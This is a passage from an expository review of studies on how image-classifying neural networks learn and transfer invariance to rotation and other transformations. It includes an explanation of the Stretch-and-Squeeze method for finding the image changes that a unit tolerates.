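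They explain this with a theory of infinitely wide networks, which classify a new image by its similarity to the training images, using a measure that the architecture fixes in advance. Such a network succeeds if the classes are far apart and the training angles are close together. It fills the gaps between nearby angles without learning a general rule for rotation. Similarly, a classifier that memorised its training images and could match digits rotated by up to 20° would recognise an upright digit if the nearest stored copies were 10° away, but not if they were 45° away.

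Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that designers haven't built in. But in their own experiments, a convolutional network with global average pooling made very small errors on rotated digits, although its design doesn't guarantee invariance to rotation. They suspect it picks up local details that rotated copies share. They also acknowledge that the theory assumes a fixed measure of similarity, whereas real networks can learn new features.

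*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also found limited transfer. It trained fully connected networks on either digits or pictures of clothing, rotated in steps of 90°. The networks' outputs were more stable for the kind of image they were trained on than for the other kind.

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found more transfer between similar objects. They trained networks to recognise 50 individual objects, such as 50 aeroplanes. The training images showed 10 to 40 of them from all directions and the rest only from a narrow range. The more objects the images showed from all directions, the better the networks recognised the others at new angles, even though the total number of images stayed the same. Recognition improved mostly for rotations within the picture, not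 for turns that revealed another side of the object.

Cooper and colleagues also measured invariance in the layer just before the class scores. A unit's invariance score is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are its average activations for familiar and new angles, so activations of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.86. Scores for the fully seen and partly seen objects rose and fell together. Cooper and colleagues suggest that units responding to features common to both groups spread the invariance from one to the other. This is plausible, but they didn't disable any units, so the evidence doesn't show that recognition at new angles depends on these units.

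Together, the experiments suggest that transfer is partial. Networks can reuse what they have learned about rotation when objects share features and have many training images, as in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, where every object had 4,000. They are much less able to do so when each object has only five. There may also be no rotation invariance to locate in networks trained on ordinary photographs. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) compared trained and untrained networks at the layer just before the classifier. Training on ImageNet increased invariance to shifts and to changes of colour and lighting, but reduced invariance to rotation.

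### Searching for changes that a unit ignores

Most of these studies start with a list of transformations and measure the response to each. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead search for the changes that a unit tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), starts with a reference image x* that strongly activates a chosen unit, such as the one that gives the score for "cup". It then looks for an image x that makes

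‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(x*)‖ as large as possible and |u(x) − u(x*)| as small as possible,

where aₖ is the list of activations at a chosen layer k, and u is the activation of the unit. Layer 0 is the image itself. An evolutionary algorithm varies 4,096 numbers, a generative model turns them into images, and the algorithm favours images that no other candidate beats on both goals. It needs only the activations, so it could also work with recordings from real neurons.

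Tausani and colleagues applied SnS to 77 output units of a ResNet50 made more robust by training on images altered to fool it. When they maximised the pixel difference from a reference image, the resulting images were further from it than ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. The units' activation fell by 34% on average, so the response was only roughly preserved. Strong rotations, shifts and rescaling reduced activation much more, even though they changed the pixels less.

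The kind of change depended on the layer at which they maximised the difference.

| Layer | What mainly changed in the images |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightness and contrast |
| Middle convolutional layer | Texture and colour |
| Deep convolutional layer | Pose, viewpoint or number of objects |

These are the researchers' own approximate descriptions, but a simple classifier could identify from an image which layer they had used, with over 80% accuracy for the robust network and almost perfect accuracy for an ordinary ResNet50.

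Any difference that is large at layer k but hardly affects the output must lose its influence after layer k. Differences in pose were still present in the deep layer, so the network must have become invariant to them very late. Images from the pixel search differed from the reference mainly in the first layers, which suggests that the network becomes invariant to brightness and contrast earlier. A single network can therefore become invariant to different changes at different depths. However, a pixel search favours brightness changes because they alter every pixel, so the absence of other changes doesn't show that the network is sensitive to them.

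#### Compared with a fixed list

A unit that adds two pixels shows the difference between the approaches. It outputs 6 for the image (5, 1), and a swap test would find that (1, 5) also gives 6. SnS would find (0, 6), which gives 6 too but is further from (5, 1) and can't be produced by a swap. The swap test checks whether swapping the pixels changes the output, and it can be repeated on every image. SnS can reveal tolerated changes that nobody thought to test, but it finds individual images rather than a rule that applies to others.

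A fixed list also contains only changes that keep an image's class, while SnS isn't limited to such changes. To see whether the images SnS produced still looked like their class, Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort them into 12 categories. For the robust network, people recognised the images from the pixel search best and those from the deep layer worst. For the ordinary network, the order was reversed. If a network still classifies an image as a cup but people can't recognise it, that suggests excessive invariance, which tests with ordinary rotations would miss.

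SnS could also distinguish two of the networks built by hand. In the memorising network, (2, 1, 0, 0) and its upside-down copy (0, 0, 2, 1) have very different representations just before the classifier but get the same score, so a search at that layer could find the copy. In the aligning network, both inputs are represented as (1, 0) at that layer, so the same search would have no difference to enlarge.
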